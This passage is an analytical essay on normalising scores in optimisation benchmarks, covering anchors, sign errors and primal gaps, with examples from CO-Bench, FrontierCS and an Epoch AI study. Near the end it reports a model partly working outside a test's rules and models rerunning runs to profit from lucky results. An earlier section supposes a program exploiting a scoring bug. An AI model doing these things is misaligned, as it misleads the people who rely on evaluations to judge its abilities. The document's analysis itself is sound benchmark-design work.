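Hassin and Khuller (2001), in *z-Approximations*, measure the same thing by distance from the optimum instead of from the worst solution. A fast algorithm is an *α z-approximation* if its solution's distance from the optimum is never more than *α* times the distance between the optimum and the worst solution. Its differential ratio is then at least 1 − *α*. For the travelling salesman problem with roads that are equally long in both directions, they achieve *α* = 1/3, so the differential ratio is at least 2/3.

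This guarantee holds for arbitrary road lengths, even where a detour is shorter than the direct road. For the same general problem, Lenstra, Rinnooy Kan and van Emde Boas (1978), in *Interfaces between Computer Science and Operations Research*, report that unless P = NP, no fast method can always stay within a fixed percentage of the optimum.

Both results are correct, and adding a constant helps explain why they differ. If every road becomes longer by the same large amount, no detour is shorter than the direct road, which makes a percentage guarantee much easier to obtain. Every tour uses the same number of roads, so all tours grow by the same amount and the differential ratio doesn't change. A guarantee for the easier instances therefore carries over to the general problem under the differential ratio, but not under the percentage error.

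A route with a differential ratio of 2/3 can still be terrible. If the shortest tour is 100 kilometres and the longest is 10,000, a guaranteed ratio of 2/3 allows a route of 3,400 kilometres.

### The cost of using the worst solution

Suppose the worst tour on Route A costs 600. The greedy tour then has a differential ratio of 475/500, or 0.95, and the submission has 490/500, or 0.98. All the solutions a company would seriously consider score between 0.95 and 1. The plain ratio score gives the greedy tour 0.80, so it separates these solutions better.

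The compression can also depend on the lengths of roads that no sensible route would use. Programmers often represent a closed road as a very long one so that good routes avoid it. If this raises the length of the worst tour to 10,600, the greedy tour scores 0.998 and the submission 0.999. Changing the length assigned to the closed road changes every score.

The worst solution can also be hard to find. It is obvious for guest lists, but Ausiello and Paschos note that the worst tour for a travelling salesman is the longest one, which is as hard to find as the shortest.

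Several other anchors avoid this search. Aiello, Burattini and colleagues (1979), in *Towards a general principle of evaluation for approximate algorithms*, proposed using a trivial solution that needs no computation, such as an empty bag. *Classically-Boosted Quantum Optimization Algorithm* (2022) uses the average value of a random guess, so a solution worse than that average gets a negative score. The proof of invariance holds for all these anchors, provided that they transform along with the objective. Different anchors still give different scores. Krarup and Pruzan (1986), in *Assessment of approximate algorithms*, warn that even a plausible reference value can lead to disputable conclusions.

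A greedy solution is usually quick to compute, and using it as the baseline devotes the scale to differences that matter in practice. On Route A, the tours between 125 and 100 then cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the submission scores 0.60 instead of 0.98. A positive score also means that the submission beat a simple method.

In exchange, the designer gives up the guarantee that every feasible solution scores at least 0, and has to decide how to score solutions worse than greedy. The score no longer shows where a solution lies in the full range of possibilities, and it depends on how good the greedy solution is.

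Less obviously, an affine transformation may also change which solution the greedy algorithm chooses. In the earlier example of a van with three customers on a straight road, the greedy route is 16 kilometres long and the shortest is 14. If the western customer lives across a bridge whose toll costs as much as 2 kilometres of driving in each direction, every route crosses the bridge twice and costs the equivalent of 4 kilometres more. The old greedy route should then cost 20, and the new optimum 18.

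But the greedy algorithm chooses a different route when its costs include the toll. At the first customer, the toll raises the cost of going west from 3 to 5, while continuing east still costs 4. The van therefore continues east and completes an optimal route costing 18. If that route is also the reference, the two anchors are equal and the score's denominator is zero, even though the toll is the same for every route. The worst route, by contrast, is still the worst after the toll. To keep the score invariant, an evaluator can store the original greedy route and recalculate its cost instead of running the greedy algorithm again.

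### When a plain ratio is the right choice

*Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) recommends the relative excess over the optimum instead of the absolute difference, because absolute differences depend on the scale of the objective. A ratio is the same in euros and cents, but it still depends on where zero lies. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) scores programs by plain ratios and explains that these are well defined because all the optimal values are positive. That condition is necessary but not enough to make the ratio meaningful. The tours with the 900-euro fee also have positive costs, and the fee still changes their ratios.

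A plain ratio is appropriate when zero has a real meaning and "twice as much" is a useful statement about the objective. Running time meets both conditions, because zero seconds means no waiting and a program that takes 2 seconds occupies a computer twice as long as one that takes 1.

For running time, a ratio score even has an advantage over the two-anchor score, because it stays the same whether the designer measures time or speed. Suppose the baseline takes 4 seconds, the submission 2 and the reference 1. The submission's ratio score is 0.50 in both seconds and runs per second. Its two-anchor score is 0.67 in seconds but (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33, in runs per second. Converting time to speed is not an affine transformation, so the proof does not apply.

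The designer still has to decide what the measured time includes. If two programs need 0.1 and 0.2 seconds for a calculation, the slower one has a ratio score of 0.50. If each also needs 0.9 seconds to start, the totals are 1.0 and 1.1 seconds and the score is 0.91. The score of 0.91 suits a user who starts the program for every calculation, and 0.50 suits one who starts it once and runs thousands of calculations.

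## Sign conventions: minimising, negative values and zero

Subtracting 90 euros of wages from every cost on Route A left the reference at 10. If the company subtracted 105 euros instead, the reference would be −5, and dividing by it would reverse the ranking. Negative objective values are common. They arise when the objective is a profit that can become a loss, or when a programmer negates a cost so that higher is better.

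### Turning a cost into something to maximise

When lower values are better, a designer can make better solutions score higher either by dividing the reference's value by the solution's or by negating both values. Under negation, a tour with a value of 110 becomes −110 and the reference's 100 becomes −100, which is higher. *Frontier-Eng* negates the weights of its steel structures.

Negating the values leaves the two-anchor score at 0.60, but it doesn't make a ratio reward better tours, because the two minus signs cancel. The usual ratio for maximising gives the submission (−110)/(−100), or 1.10, and the greedy tour 1.25, so the worst of the three tours gets the highest score. The designer would still have to invert the ratio.

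Combining the two methods causes a different error when the formula uses an absolute value. Suppose a task's author has already negated the costs, but the scoring code still treats the task as minimisation and computes (baseline − value)/|baseline|. The submission scores (−125 + 110)/125, or −0.12, although its tour costs 110 and the greedy tour costs 125. A tour costing 140, which is worse than greedy, scores +0.12. Clamping raises the first score to 0 but leaves the second at 0.12, so a program searching for a higher score would make its tours longer.

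### Losses, gains and zero

Suppose the customers on Route A pay for their deliveries and the objective is now to maximise profit. The three tours still cost 125, 110 and 100, so which of them make a loss depends on the revenue. The table uses the maximising formulas without absolute values.

| Revenue | Greedy profit | Submission profit | Reference profit | Greedy ratio score | Submission ratio score | Submission relative gain | Submission two-anchor score |
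|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75 | 90 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 125 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 0.60 | undefined | 0.60 |
| 105 | −20 | −5 | 5 | −4 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.60 |
| 100 | −25 | −10 | 0 | undefined | undefined | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 | −35 | −20 | −10 | 3.50 | 2 | −0.43 | 0.60 |

When revenue is 90, every tour makes a loss, and the ratio score ranks greedy above the submission and the submission above the reference, because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. The order reverses whenever the reference value is negative, even if the submission's is not. A tour that earned a profit of 5 against the reference's loss of 10 would score −0.50, the lowest of all.

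When revenue is 105, the reference is positive and the order is right, but both loss-making tours have negative scores. A clamp would give both 0 and hide that one loses four times as much as the other. The relative gain has the wrong sign in the last three rows because the baseline is negative. Dividing by the baseline's absolute value would correct the sign, but the gain would still be undefined for a baseline of zero.

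For costs, the inverted ratio also fails when the submission's cost falls to zero or below. If the reference costs 10, a submission costing 1 scores 10, but if a rebate lowers its cost to −1, it scores −10.

A reference cost of zero makes the score all or nothing. Suppose the objective is the number of late parcels and the reference has none. A plan with one late parcel scores 0/1 and a plan with 50 scores 0/50, so both get 0, while a perfect plan gives 0/0. One fix is to add 1 to both numbers, so that these plans score 0.50, 0.02 and 1. The added 1 has a natural meaning for parcels, but if the objective is total delay, the score depends on the unit. A one-hour delay scores 0.50 when recorded in hours and 1/61, or about 0.02, when recorded in minutes.

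The two-anchor score is 0.60 in every row, even where an anchor is zero, as the invariance proof requires.

### A reference that is worse than the baseline

The two-anchor score can also give a worse submission a higher score if the reference is worse than the baseline. This can happen when the greedy method beats the stored solution on one instance, or when someone enters the anchors in the wrong order. Suppose the task is to maximise, the baseline is 100 and the reference is 95. The denominator is then 95 − 100 = −5. A submission of 90 gets (−10)/(−5) = 2, which the clamp lowers to 1, the maximum score. A better submission of 110 gets 10/(−5) = −2, which the clamp raises to 0.

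The baseline still scores 0 and the reference still scores 1, so checking only those two scores would not reveal the error. Taking the absolute value of the denominator restores the correct order, with a submission of 110 scoring 2 and a submission of 90 scoring −2, but the reference now scores −1.

If the reference is worse than the baseline, no formula can fix the scoring, because giving the baseline 0 and the reference 1 means a worse solution scores higher than a better one. The evaluator should therefore compare the two before scoring anything, and reject the instance or replace the reference if the reference is worse.

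### The primal gap

Researchers who compare software for mixed-integer programming have a measure with explicit rules for signs and zeros. In this kind of problem, the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* converts every maximisation problem to minimisation by multiplying the objective by −1, so negative values are routine in this field.

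The *primal gap* measures how far a feasible solution is from the optimum, or from the best-known solution where the optimum is unknown. Berthold (2012), in *Measuring the Impact of Primal Heuristics*, defines it in three cases:

- It is 0 if both values are zero.
- It is 1 if the values have opposite signs.
- Otherwise, it is the absolute difference between the values divided by the larger of their absolute values.

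The fraction in the third case is at most 1 when the two values have the same sign, but it would lie between 1 and 2 if they had opposite signs. For example, a solution of −5 against an optimum of 5 would give 10/5 = 2, so the second case sets the gap to 1 instead. Keeping the gap between 0 and 1 is useful because Berthold adds it up over a solver's running time to get the *primal integral*, counting it as 1 until the solver finds a solution.

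Negating both values leaves the primal gap unchanged, so it works the same way for minimisation and maximisation. But the gap loses detail when the two values have opposite signs or the optimal value is 0. In a minimisation problem with an optimal value of −10, solutions with values of 1 and 1,000,000 both have a gap of 1, the same as having no solution. If the optimal value is 0, every suboptimal solution has a gap of 1.

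*Introduction and Concepts* has a different rule for the *primal-dual gap*, which compares a solution's value with a proven limit on the optimum. This gap is infinite if the two values have opposite signs or if only one of them is zero. When minimising, a solution with a value of 1 and a proven lower limit of −1 therefore has an infinite gap, although it is within 2 units of the optimum.

GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) modifies the primal gap to compare solvers on 233 instances. The penalty is 2 for finding no solution and 1 for a solution with the wrong sign. GAMS argues that for a business, no feasible plan is much worse than a poor one. This choice has a large effect on weak solvers such as the open-source Cbc, which found no feasible solution to 42 of the instances. These alone contribute 0.36 to its average primal integral of 0.54, but would contribute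 0.18 under Berthold's rule.

GAMS also sets the penalty to 0 when the solution and the optimum are both within a millionth of zero. This avoids penalties for rounding errors, but the result depends on the unit. If the optimum is 0 and a solution's value is half a gram, the penalty is 1 when the data are in grams and 0 when they are in tonnes.

As a third change, GAMS drops the absolute value in the numerator and uses the solution's value minus the recorded optimum, because every instance in the benchmark is a minimisation problem. This matters when a solver beats the recorded value. A solution with a value of 90 against a recorded 100 would have a penalty of −0.10, but Berthold's formula gives it a gap of +0.10, as if it were worse than the recorded value. If the recorded value is a true optimum, no solution can be better, so the two numerators agree.

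### The formula in *CO-Bench*

Many benchmarks use best-known solutions, which someone may beat. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CO-Bench*, asked language models to write algorithms for 36 optimisation problems, including bin packing, aircraft landing and crew scheduling. Each algorithm has 10 seconds per instance. If *h* is the value of its solution and *h\** is the optimal or best-known value, the printed score is

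min(|*h*|, |*h\**|) / max(|*h*|, |*h\**|)

An error or an infeasible solution scores 0. Sun and colleagues call the measure "similar to" Berthold's primal gap, and for two values of the same sign it is exactly 1 minus that gap. The absolute difference between two such values is the larger absolute value minus the smaller, so

1 − gap = 1 − (max − min)/max = min/max

When the result and the reference have opposite signs, their absolute difference is the sum of their absolute values, so this derivation fails. Berthold has a separate rule for this case that sets the gap to 1, which corresponds to a score of 0. The printed formula omits that rule and ignores the signs, so a result of −100 against a reference of +100 scores 1. On Route A with a revenue of 105, the submission that loses 5 would get full marks against a reference that earns 5. The formula also lacks a rule for when both values are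 zero, which gives 0/0.

Opposite signs may seldom arise in this benchmark, since tour lengths and numbers of bins are never negative. The more serious problem, which can affect any of its objectives, is that a program loses points for beating the best-known result. If the best-known cost is 100, a program that matches it scores 1.00, but one that finds a solution costing 90 scores 90/100, or 0.90, about the same as one that finds a solution costing 111.

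Sun and colleagues report that AI-written algorithms beat the best-known solutions on three problems. If a system's costs were 2% below the best-known costs on every instance of three minimisation problems, the printed formula would give it 0.98 on each, whereas dividing the best-known cost by the system's cost would give 1.02. Over 36 problems, the choice of formula would change the system's average by about 0.003, which is more than the 0.0022 gap between the two best systems in the paper's results (0.8423 and 0.8401).

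The printed formula also conflicts with the paper's "survival rate", the share of instances on which a solution reaches more than 99% of the reference score. Sun and colleagues intend this measure to credit only solutions that are very close to the previous best or better. Under the printed formula, a solution to a minimisation problem with a value 2% below the record would score 0.98 and get no credit.

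The conference version, *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026), repeats both the formula and the claim about three problems, but the benchmark's code seems to work differently. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests its own search system on the benchmark and describes the scoring that the benchmark implements. For a positive reference, the score is *h*/*h\** when maximising and *h\**/*h* when minimising, with no cap, so a value of 90 against a reference of 100 scores 1.11 when minimising. When the reference is zero, the code shifts the values before dividing. If this description is right, the benchmark does reward new records, and the error is in the printed formula.

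A related benchmark from the same team has the problem in its code. The scoring function for the travelling salesman problem in CO-Bench's *FrontierCO / TSP /config.py* is

1 − |score − best| / max(score, best)

For positive lengths this equals the printed formula, so a tour of 90 against a best-known 100 again scores 0.90. The code takes no absolute values in the denominator, which is harmless for tour lengths but would cause errors for negated costs. Against a reference of −100, results of −90 and −110 would score 1.11 and 1.10, so any result better or worse than the reference would score higher than one that matched it.

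### Shifting values until they are positive

Another way to handle negative values is to add a constant that makes them all positive and use an ordinary ratio. GAMS provides a script that does this as an alternative to its sign rules. The size of the constant then affects every result, as the depot fee did on Route A.

*Frontier-Eng* chooses the constant separately for each task. Besides average ranks, it reports how often a system comes close to the best result. For this it replaces each system's score with

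score − worst + 1

where "worst" is the lowest score any system achieved on the task. It then divides the best shifted score by the system's own. The best system has a ratio of 1, and larger ratios are worse.

The subtraction removes the effect of any constant in the objective, but adding 1 makes the ratio depend on the units. Suppose two systems design structures weighing 100 and 90 kilograms, so their scores are −100 and −90. The shifted scores are 1 and 11, and the heavier structure has a ratio of 11, which puts it far behind the best. In tonnes, the scores are −0.10 and −0.09, the shifted scores are 1 and 1.01, and the ratio is 1.01, which puts the same structure almost level with the best.

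*Frontier-Eng* counts a ratio of up to 1.1 as close to the best. GPT-5.4 was close to the best on 33 of the 47 tasks, and best or tied for best on 24. The count of 33 depends on the units used to score each task, but the count of 24 does not. On a task scored from 0 to 1, systems with 0.72 and 0.80 would have a ratio of 1.08 and count as close. On an encryption task, speeds of 499.8 and 500 megabits per second would have a ratio of 1.2 and would not count as close, although they differ by only 0.04%.

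The ratio also depends on the weakest competitor. If a third system designs a structure of 1,000 kilograms, the shifted scores of the first two become 901 and 911, and their ratio falls from 11 to 1.01.

*Frontier-Eng* acknowledges that its ratios refer to the shifted scale and calls this a necessary drawback of including tasks with negative scores. The drawback seems avoidable, because each task's feasible starting solution could be the low anchor and the best result found could be the high one. If the starting structure weighed 120 kilograms, the 100-kilogram structure would score (120 − 100)/(120 − 90), or 0.67, whether weight was measured in kilograms or tonnes. Tasks on which no system improved the starting solution would need a separate rule.

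The gap measure in the solver CP-SAT also depends on units. In the forum discussion *Primal Integral CP-SAT*, one of the solver's developers says they avoid a relative gap because a constant offset in the objective would change it. They use the logarithm of 1 plus the absolute difference between the best solution and the proven limit. This works for minimising and maximising, and for values of any sign. But a difference of 10 kilograms gives a natural logarithm of 2.4, while the same difference expressed in tonnes gives 0.01.

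### Four tests for sign errors

A designer can catch most of these errors by scoring a few made-up solutions and checking four properties:

1. The baseline scores 0.
2. The reference scores 1.
3. A better solution never scores lower than a worse one. The trial solutions should include some worse than the baseline and some better than the reference, with values on both sides of zero if the objective allows them.
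4. Negating the task changes nothing. If the designer multiplies every objective value by −1 and switches between minimising and maximising, all the scores stay the same.

The table applies the tests to the formulas above. For the last three rows, the original task has positive costs to minimise.

| Formula | Baseline scores 0 | Reference scores 1 | Better never scores lower | Negation changes nothing |
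|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-anchor score, anchors in the right order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two-anchor score, reference worse than baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The same with an absolute value in the denominator | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ratio score with a separate formula for each direction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Printed formula in *CO-Bench* | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
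| Travelling salesman code in *FrontierCO* | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A ratio score fails the first test by design because it has no baseline, so a designer who wants a ratio can ignore that failure. A formula that fails the fourth test is safe only while all the values are positive.

The tests should run before any clamp. In the earlier example, where the task's author negated a cost and the scoring code then treated it as a cost again, the submission scores −0.12 and the reference scores −0.20, which fails the third test. After clamping, both score 0 and the test passes.

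## How the choice of baseline changes the score

A two-anchor score can pass all four tests and still mislead. The tests check that the baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1, but not whether either solution was a sensible choice. Suppose a random tour on Route A costs 400, and a standard solver stopped after one second finds a tour of 112. The greedy tour still costs 125 and the best-known tour 100, while an experienced human planner manages 105. The submission of 110 then has six possible scores:

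| Baseline | Reference: human planner (105) | Reference: best known (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tour (400) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Greedy tour (125) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| One-second solver (112) | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Every competent tour scores close to 1 against the random baseline. Against the one-second solver, the same submission scores just above 0, and the greedy tour scores about −1.

### Six kinds of anchor

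| Anchor | Score of 0 if it is the baseline | Score of 1 if it is the reference | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial or random solution | No better than making no effort | Seldom used | The designer, in a few lines of code |
| Greedy heuristic | No better than a simple method | Seldom used | The designer, who writes one program and runs it on every instance |
| Time-limited solver | No better than standard software in that time | As good as standard software in that time | The designer, who chooses the solver, the machine and the time limit |
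| Best-known solution | Seldom used | Level with the best result anyone has recorded | Other researchers, often over many years |
| Human expert | No better than this expert | As good as this expert | The expert, who must be willing to attempt every task |
| Published code | No better than the published method | As good as the published method | The paper's authors, and a designer who gets their code to run |

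Best-known solutions may be a harder baseline than they appear, because they can come from different teams or longer runs. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run programs, on five optimisation problems. Three come from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, an industrial competition. For the 2022 truck-loading problem, the baseline for each instance is the lowest cost among the scored entries in the contest's final phase. Different teams can hold the record on different instances, so an average score of 1 may be better than any single team achieved. For the 2020 problem, some comparisons use the best published result from runs of either 15 or 90 minutes, although the programs in the study have only 15 minutes.

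Where no good record exists, a time-limited solver can supply the reference, but that solver may also be one of the methods being scored. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 machine-learning methods with leading conventional software on eight problems. Where the best-known solutions were missing or outdated, it uses the result of running the leading solver for up to two hours. For the problem of choosing where to build facilities of limited capacity, that solver is Gurobi, a commercial program. With an hour per instance, Gurobi has a gap of 0.00% on the easier instances of this problem. If Gurobi proved its solutions optimal, this figure is a fair measure of their quality. Otherwise, it may only show that running Gurobi for a second hour improves its solutions little.

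When the baseline is a human expert, the score depends heavily on how the designer selects the tasks. Each algorithmic task in *FrontierCS* comes with an expert's solution, and a reviewer must confirm that this solution is significantly stronger than the best model's. Mang and colleagues report that the human experts average 95 on these tasks, while the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averages 29. The review rule excludes tasks on which a model had already caught up, so the experts were almost certain to lead by some margin. The scores therefore cannot show how often experts lead on problems of this type in general.

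Designers also have to construct references where none exist. In the Square Packing task, human packers have set records for up to 100 squares. For larger numbers, Mang and colleagues build the reference from four copies of the reference packing for a quarter as many squares, rounded up. With 121 squares, each copy has to hold 31, so its side is at least √31, or about 5.57. The whole container's side is therefore at least 11.13. But 11 rows of 11 squares fit into a container with a side of exactly 11, so the constructed reference is worse than the baseline. A separate rule gives this perfect packing 100 points. A container with a side of 11.1, which is worse than the baseline, meets the printed conditions for both 0 points and at least 95 points.

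### How good greedy solutions are

A greedy baseline is the same simple method on every instance, but the quality of its solutions varies widely. The greedy van on the straight road drove 16 kilometres where 14 would have been enough, an excess of 14%. If all the customers had lived east of the depot, the same method would have found the shortest route.

The greedy route does worse if the customers keep alternating between the two sides at growing distances. With three more customers, 10 kilometres west, 21 kilometres east and 42 kilometres west, the nearest remaining customer is always on the other side of the depot, 1 kilometre closer than the next one on the same side. The van drives 162 kilometres when the shortest route is 126, an excess of 29%, and extending the pattern moves the excess towards a third. On general road networks the excess has no such limit, because in the worst cases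 the ratio of the greedy route's length to the shortest grows with the logarithm of the number of stops.

Greedy packing can do much worse. Suppose a bag holds 100 kilograms and there are two items, one weighing 1 kilogram and worth 2, the other weighing 100 kilograms and worth 100. The usual greedy method takes items in order of value per kilogram, highest first, so it packs the small item and then has no room for the large one. The greedy load is worth 2, and the best load is worth 100. If the bag held 10,000 kilograms and the large item weighed 10,000 kilograms and was worth 10,000, the greedy load would still be worth 2, while the best load would be worth 10,000.

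A well-known repair is to compare the greedy load with the most valuable single item that fits and keep the better of the two. The result is always worth at least half the optimum. To see why, suppose the greedy method packs items in order until one doesn't fit. The packed items plus that one are worth at least as much as any feasible load, because they use more than the whole capacity at the best available value per kilogram. So either the packed items or the extra item must be worth at least half the optimum.

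In the two-item example, the repaired method packs the large item, which is optimal. The distance between the anchors therefore falls from 98 to 0, and the score is undefined. Both the original and the repaired method fit the description "greedy baseline", so a benchmark needs to publish the baseline's code or its values.

Simple methods can also leave a lot of room for improvement on realistic instances. Feng and colleagues tested 2-opt, which reverses a stretch of a tour whenever this shortens the tour, on 29 travelling salesman instances with 1,002 to 18,512 cities. Its average primal gap was 20.09%. The primal gap is the difference in length between the tour and the best known one, divided by the length of the longer tour, so this corresponds to tours about 25% longer than the best known, much like the greedy tour on Route A.

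Stronger baselines also vary in quality from one instance to another. One of the starting programs that Lv and colleagues gave to the agents is EAX, a specialised travelling salesman solver that repeatedly combines parts of good tours into better ones. On the 33 development instances, with up to 19,402 cities, its tours were on average 0.37% longer than the best known. On the 21 larger instances for the final test, they were 2.24% longer on average, although the program had at least three times as long per run. If a two-anchor score used EAX as the baseline and the best-known tour as the reference, shortening a tour by 0.1% would add about 0.27 points to the score on a typical development instance and 0.04 on a typical test instance.

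### Why small distances carry so much weight

The denominator of the two-anchor score is fixed for each route, so each unit of cost saved adds 1 / (baseline − reference), which is 0.04 on Route A and 0.25 on Route B. The score therefore gives the most credit per unit saved where the greedy baseline is closest to the reference.

This affects where a competitor should put its effort. Suppose an engineer can spend a week either saving 5 units on Route A or saving 1 unit on Route B. The work on Route A adds 0.20 to that route's score, and the work on Route B adds 0.25. A team that wants a high average will work on Route B, although the courier company would save five times as much on Route A.

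Random variation grows by the same factor. Many optimisation programs make random choices, so their results differ from run to run. If a program's cost has a standard deviation of 1 unit on each route, its score has a standard deviation of 0.04 on Route A and 0.25 on Route B. If the designer averages the two scores and the runs are independent, Route B contributes nearly 98% of the variance of the average. Luck on Route B, where there is less to gain, could easily reverse the ranking of two systems.

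A small improvement can raise the score a lot when the baseline is close to the reference. In the delivery instance of Queiroga and colleagues with more than 8,000 customers, the best-known cost fell by 5,426 during the competition and by another 735 afterwards. If the best plan at the start of the competition scored 0 and the best at the end scored 1, the later record would score 1.14, though its plan is only 0.02% shorter than the one that scored 1. If the baseline were instead 5% above the best cost at the end of the competition, the same improvement would add only 0.004.

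If the baseline and reference values are equal, the evaluator divides by zero and the designer notices. A very small gap between them can do more harm because it raises no error. If the greedy tour has length 100.1 and the reference tour has length 100, a tour of length 101 scores −9. Without a floor on the score, this one instance can outweigh a whole set of good results.

### Minimum distances and weights

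A designer can require a minimum distance between the baseline and the reference and drop every instance that falls short of it. The remaining scores still put the baseline at 0 and the reference at 1. But the dropped instances are the ones on which the simple baseline method did well, so the benchmark will make that method look worse than it is in practice.

Another option is to keep the instance and use the minimum as the denominator. With a minimum of 5, each unit saved on Route B is worth 0.20 instead of 0.25. The greedy tour still scores 0, but the reference now scores 4/5, or 0.80, so a solution must beat the reference to earn full marks.

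Run-to-run variation is a sensible basis for the minimum distance. If the distance is at least ten times the standard deviation of a typical program's results, random variation in a single score has a standard deviation of at most 0.10. This rule also passes the affine transformation test, because a multiplier scales the distance and the standard deviation by the same factor and an added constant changes neither. A minimum of 5% of the reference's cost would fail the test, because adding the 900-euro depot fee makes every distance a smaller percentage of that cost.

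Weights deal with the slope itself. If the designer weights each route by the distance between its anchors, the benchmark score is

(25 × score on A + 4 × score on B) / 29

One unit saved on either route now adds 1/29, or about 0.034, to the score. The weighted score is the total saving divided by the total saving that the references achieve. This requires all the instances to share a unit, and it gives Route B only 14% of the weight. If a designer chose normalisation to stop large instances from dominating the average, this weighting would undo that.

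No rule suits every purpose. The weights are right for a courier company that wants to predict its fuel bill. If a researcher wants to know whether a method can find the last improvements on hard instances, the steep slope on Route B may be appropriate, as long as there are enough repeated runs to average out the luck.

### Anchors that age

An anchor that suits a benchmark at its release can be a poor choice two years later. Suppose someone finds a tour of 99 on each of the two routes and the designer updates both references to 99. The score for a submission of 110 on Route A falls from 0.60 to 15/26, or 0.58. The score for a submission of 102 on Route B falls further, from 0.50 to 2/5, or 0.40, because the anchors on that route are closer together.

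Lv and colleagues keep every reference fixed, even after a program has beaten it. On the flow-shop problem, in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order, the agents' improved programs beat the reference in 8 of 7,200 test runs, and those runs have a negative gap. Fixed references keep old and new results comparable, but as better results are found, matching the reference no longer means matching the best known result.

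*FrontierCS* has the opposite policy. When models approach or surpass the human solutions, the maintainers can replace the reference, the scoring rules or the thresholds with stricter ones. They can also keep a task's wording but give it larger inputs or tighter time and memory limits. Mang and colleagues want the benchmark to keep separating strong models while "preserving comparability across versions".

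Whether old scores remain comparable depends on what the maintainers change. If they change only the reference, there is an exact conversion for a minimisation task:

new score = old score × (baseline − old reference) / (baseline − new reference)

If the reference on Route A moves from 100 to 95, the submission's 0.60 becomes 0.60 × 25/30, or 0.50. This conversion needs the score on each instance, and it fails if the evaluator has clamped that score. Tours of 100 and 96 both scored 1 under the old reference, but should score 0.83 and 0.97 under the new one. If the inputs change or the limits tighten, no conversion is possible, and the maintainers would have to run the old systems again.

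Moving references can also hide progress. If the reference rises whenever models get near it, the best score in each version could stay below 1 for years while the solutions keep improving. Publishing the raw objective values next to the scores would show that improvement and let anyone rescore old submissions that don't need to be rerun.

### Published code as the reference

*FrontierCS 2* takes the references for 47 of its 48 tasks from published research. For each of these, Mang and colleagues started with the code released with a paper and deleted the part that implements the paper's contribution, leaving everything that part depends on. The AI agent receives the incomplete code and has to write a replacement, while the deleted code stays hidden as the reference. The remaining task is an original codebreaking challenge.

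One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. The original program computes the most important parts of a slow calculation exactly and estimates the rest. The task's designers deleted the code that chooses the parts and makes the estimates, but kept the names of the missing functions, which the rest of the program still calls. They set the thresholds by measuring the original on the paper's own workloads. A replacement must take at most 96% as long as the original, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow bands around the original's values.

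This method saves the designer most of the work of producing a strong solution, and it guarantees that the reference runs in the environment where the agent will work. But how hard the reference is to beat depends on how much room for improvement it leaves. In a task on looking up database entries privately, the original server sends the user values that are rarely needed. An agent running the model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums and cut the size of each lookup far more than any other successful run did. Most agents beat the reference on this task, but none met all the conditions on the video task. A result described as "better than the published code" can therefore represent very different levels of achievement on different tasks.

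Published references also become less informative as baselines over time, unlike records of tour lengths. The agents in *FrontierCS 2* have no internet access and cannot download the reference paper's code, but later models may have learned about that paper in training. If they have, matching the reference no longer shows that they could have found the method themselves.

### Fifteen per cent of a human method's gain

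The research group Epoch AI built a test around a paper that the tested models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for training language models that would beat a strong existing method. The reference was SDPO, a recent technique devised by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

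Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026). With the existing method at 0 and SDPO at 1, their two-anchor scores are 0.15 and 0.02.

The percentages depend heavily on the low anchor. Suppose the existing method scores 50 on some test, SDPO scores 60, Sol scores 51.5 and Fable 5 scores 50.2. These scores are invented, but they fit the published shares. If the designers had measured gains from an older method that scores 40, Sol's share would have been 11.5/20, or 58%, and Fable 5's would have been 51%. The headline would have been that AI gets more than halfway to a human innovation, and the two models would have looked almost equal. If the existing method had scored 51, Sol's share would have been 6% and Fable 5's would have been negative.

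The strong baseline seems the right choice for this test, because the aim was to find out whether the models could invent something new, and the 10 points between 40 and 50 would have been credit for work other people had already done. But we can learn little from the result about how much AI can speed up research that starts from a weaker position, where copying known methods is useful.

The score also depends on how training time is treated. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower. The 15% figure comes from comparing methods after similar training times and counting only the part of Sol's work that was within the rules.

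Noise is a bigger problem when gains are small. Both models reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. In the invented example, a lucky run that adds 1 point to the test score adds 10 percentage points to the share of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, so its 2% is best read as zero.

The high anchor, SDPO, also calls for some caution because it worked well enough to publish, and many human attempts at a new training technique presumably do not. A share of 15% therefore compares the models with a successful human project rather than an average one.

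This reference is already out of date, because newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it had been given for the method's name. Its score therefore measures how well it could implement a known idea. The newer models still did not fully match the original result, which suggests that inventing the method and implementing it are both difficult.

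### How stronger baselines change conclusions

Feng and colleagues compared 2-opt with DIFUSCO, which combines 2-opt with a neural network. The network reduced the average primal gap on the easier travelling salesman instances from 20.09% to 4.19%. Treating these averages as a single instance, with 2-opt as the baseline and the best-known tour as the reference, gives DIFUSCO a score of 0.83. The leading conventional program, LKH-3, has a gap of 0.03%. With LKH-3 as the baseline, DIFUSCO scores about −145.

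Both scores are correct. The first shows that the neural network greatly improves a simple method, while the second shows that LKH-3 is the better choice for someone who needs a short tour. Feng and colleagues draw both conclusions and add that it remains unclear whether neural networks can improve methods that are already strong.

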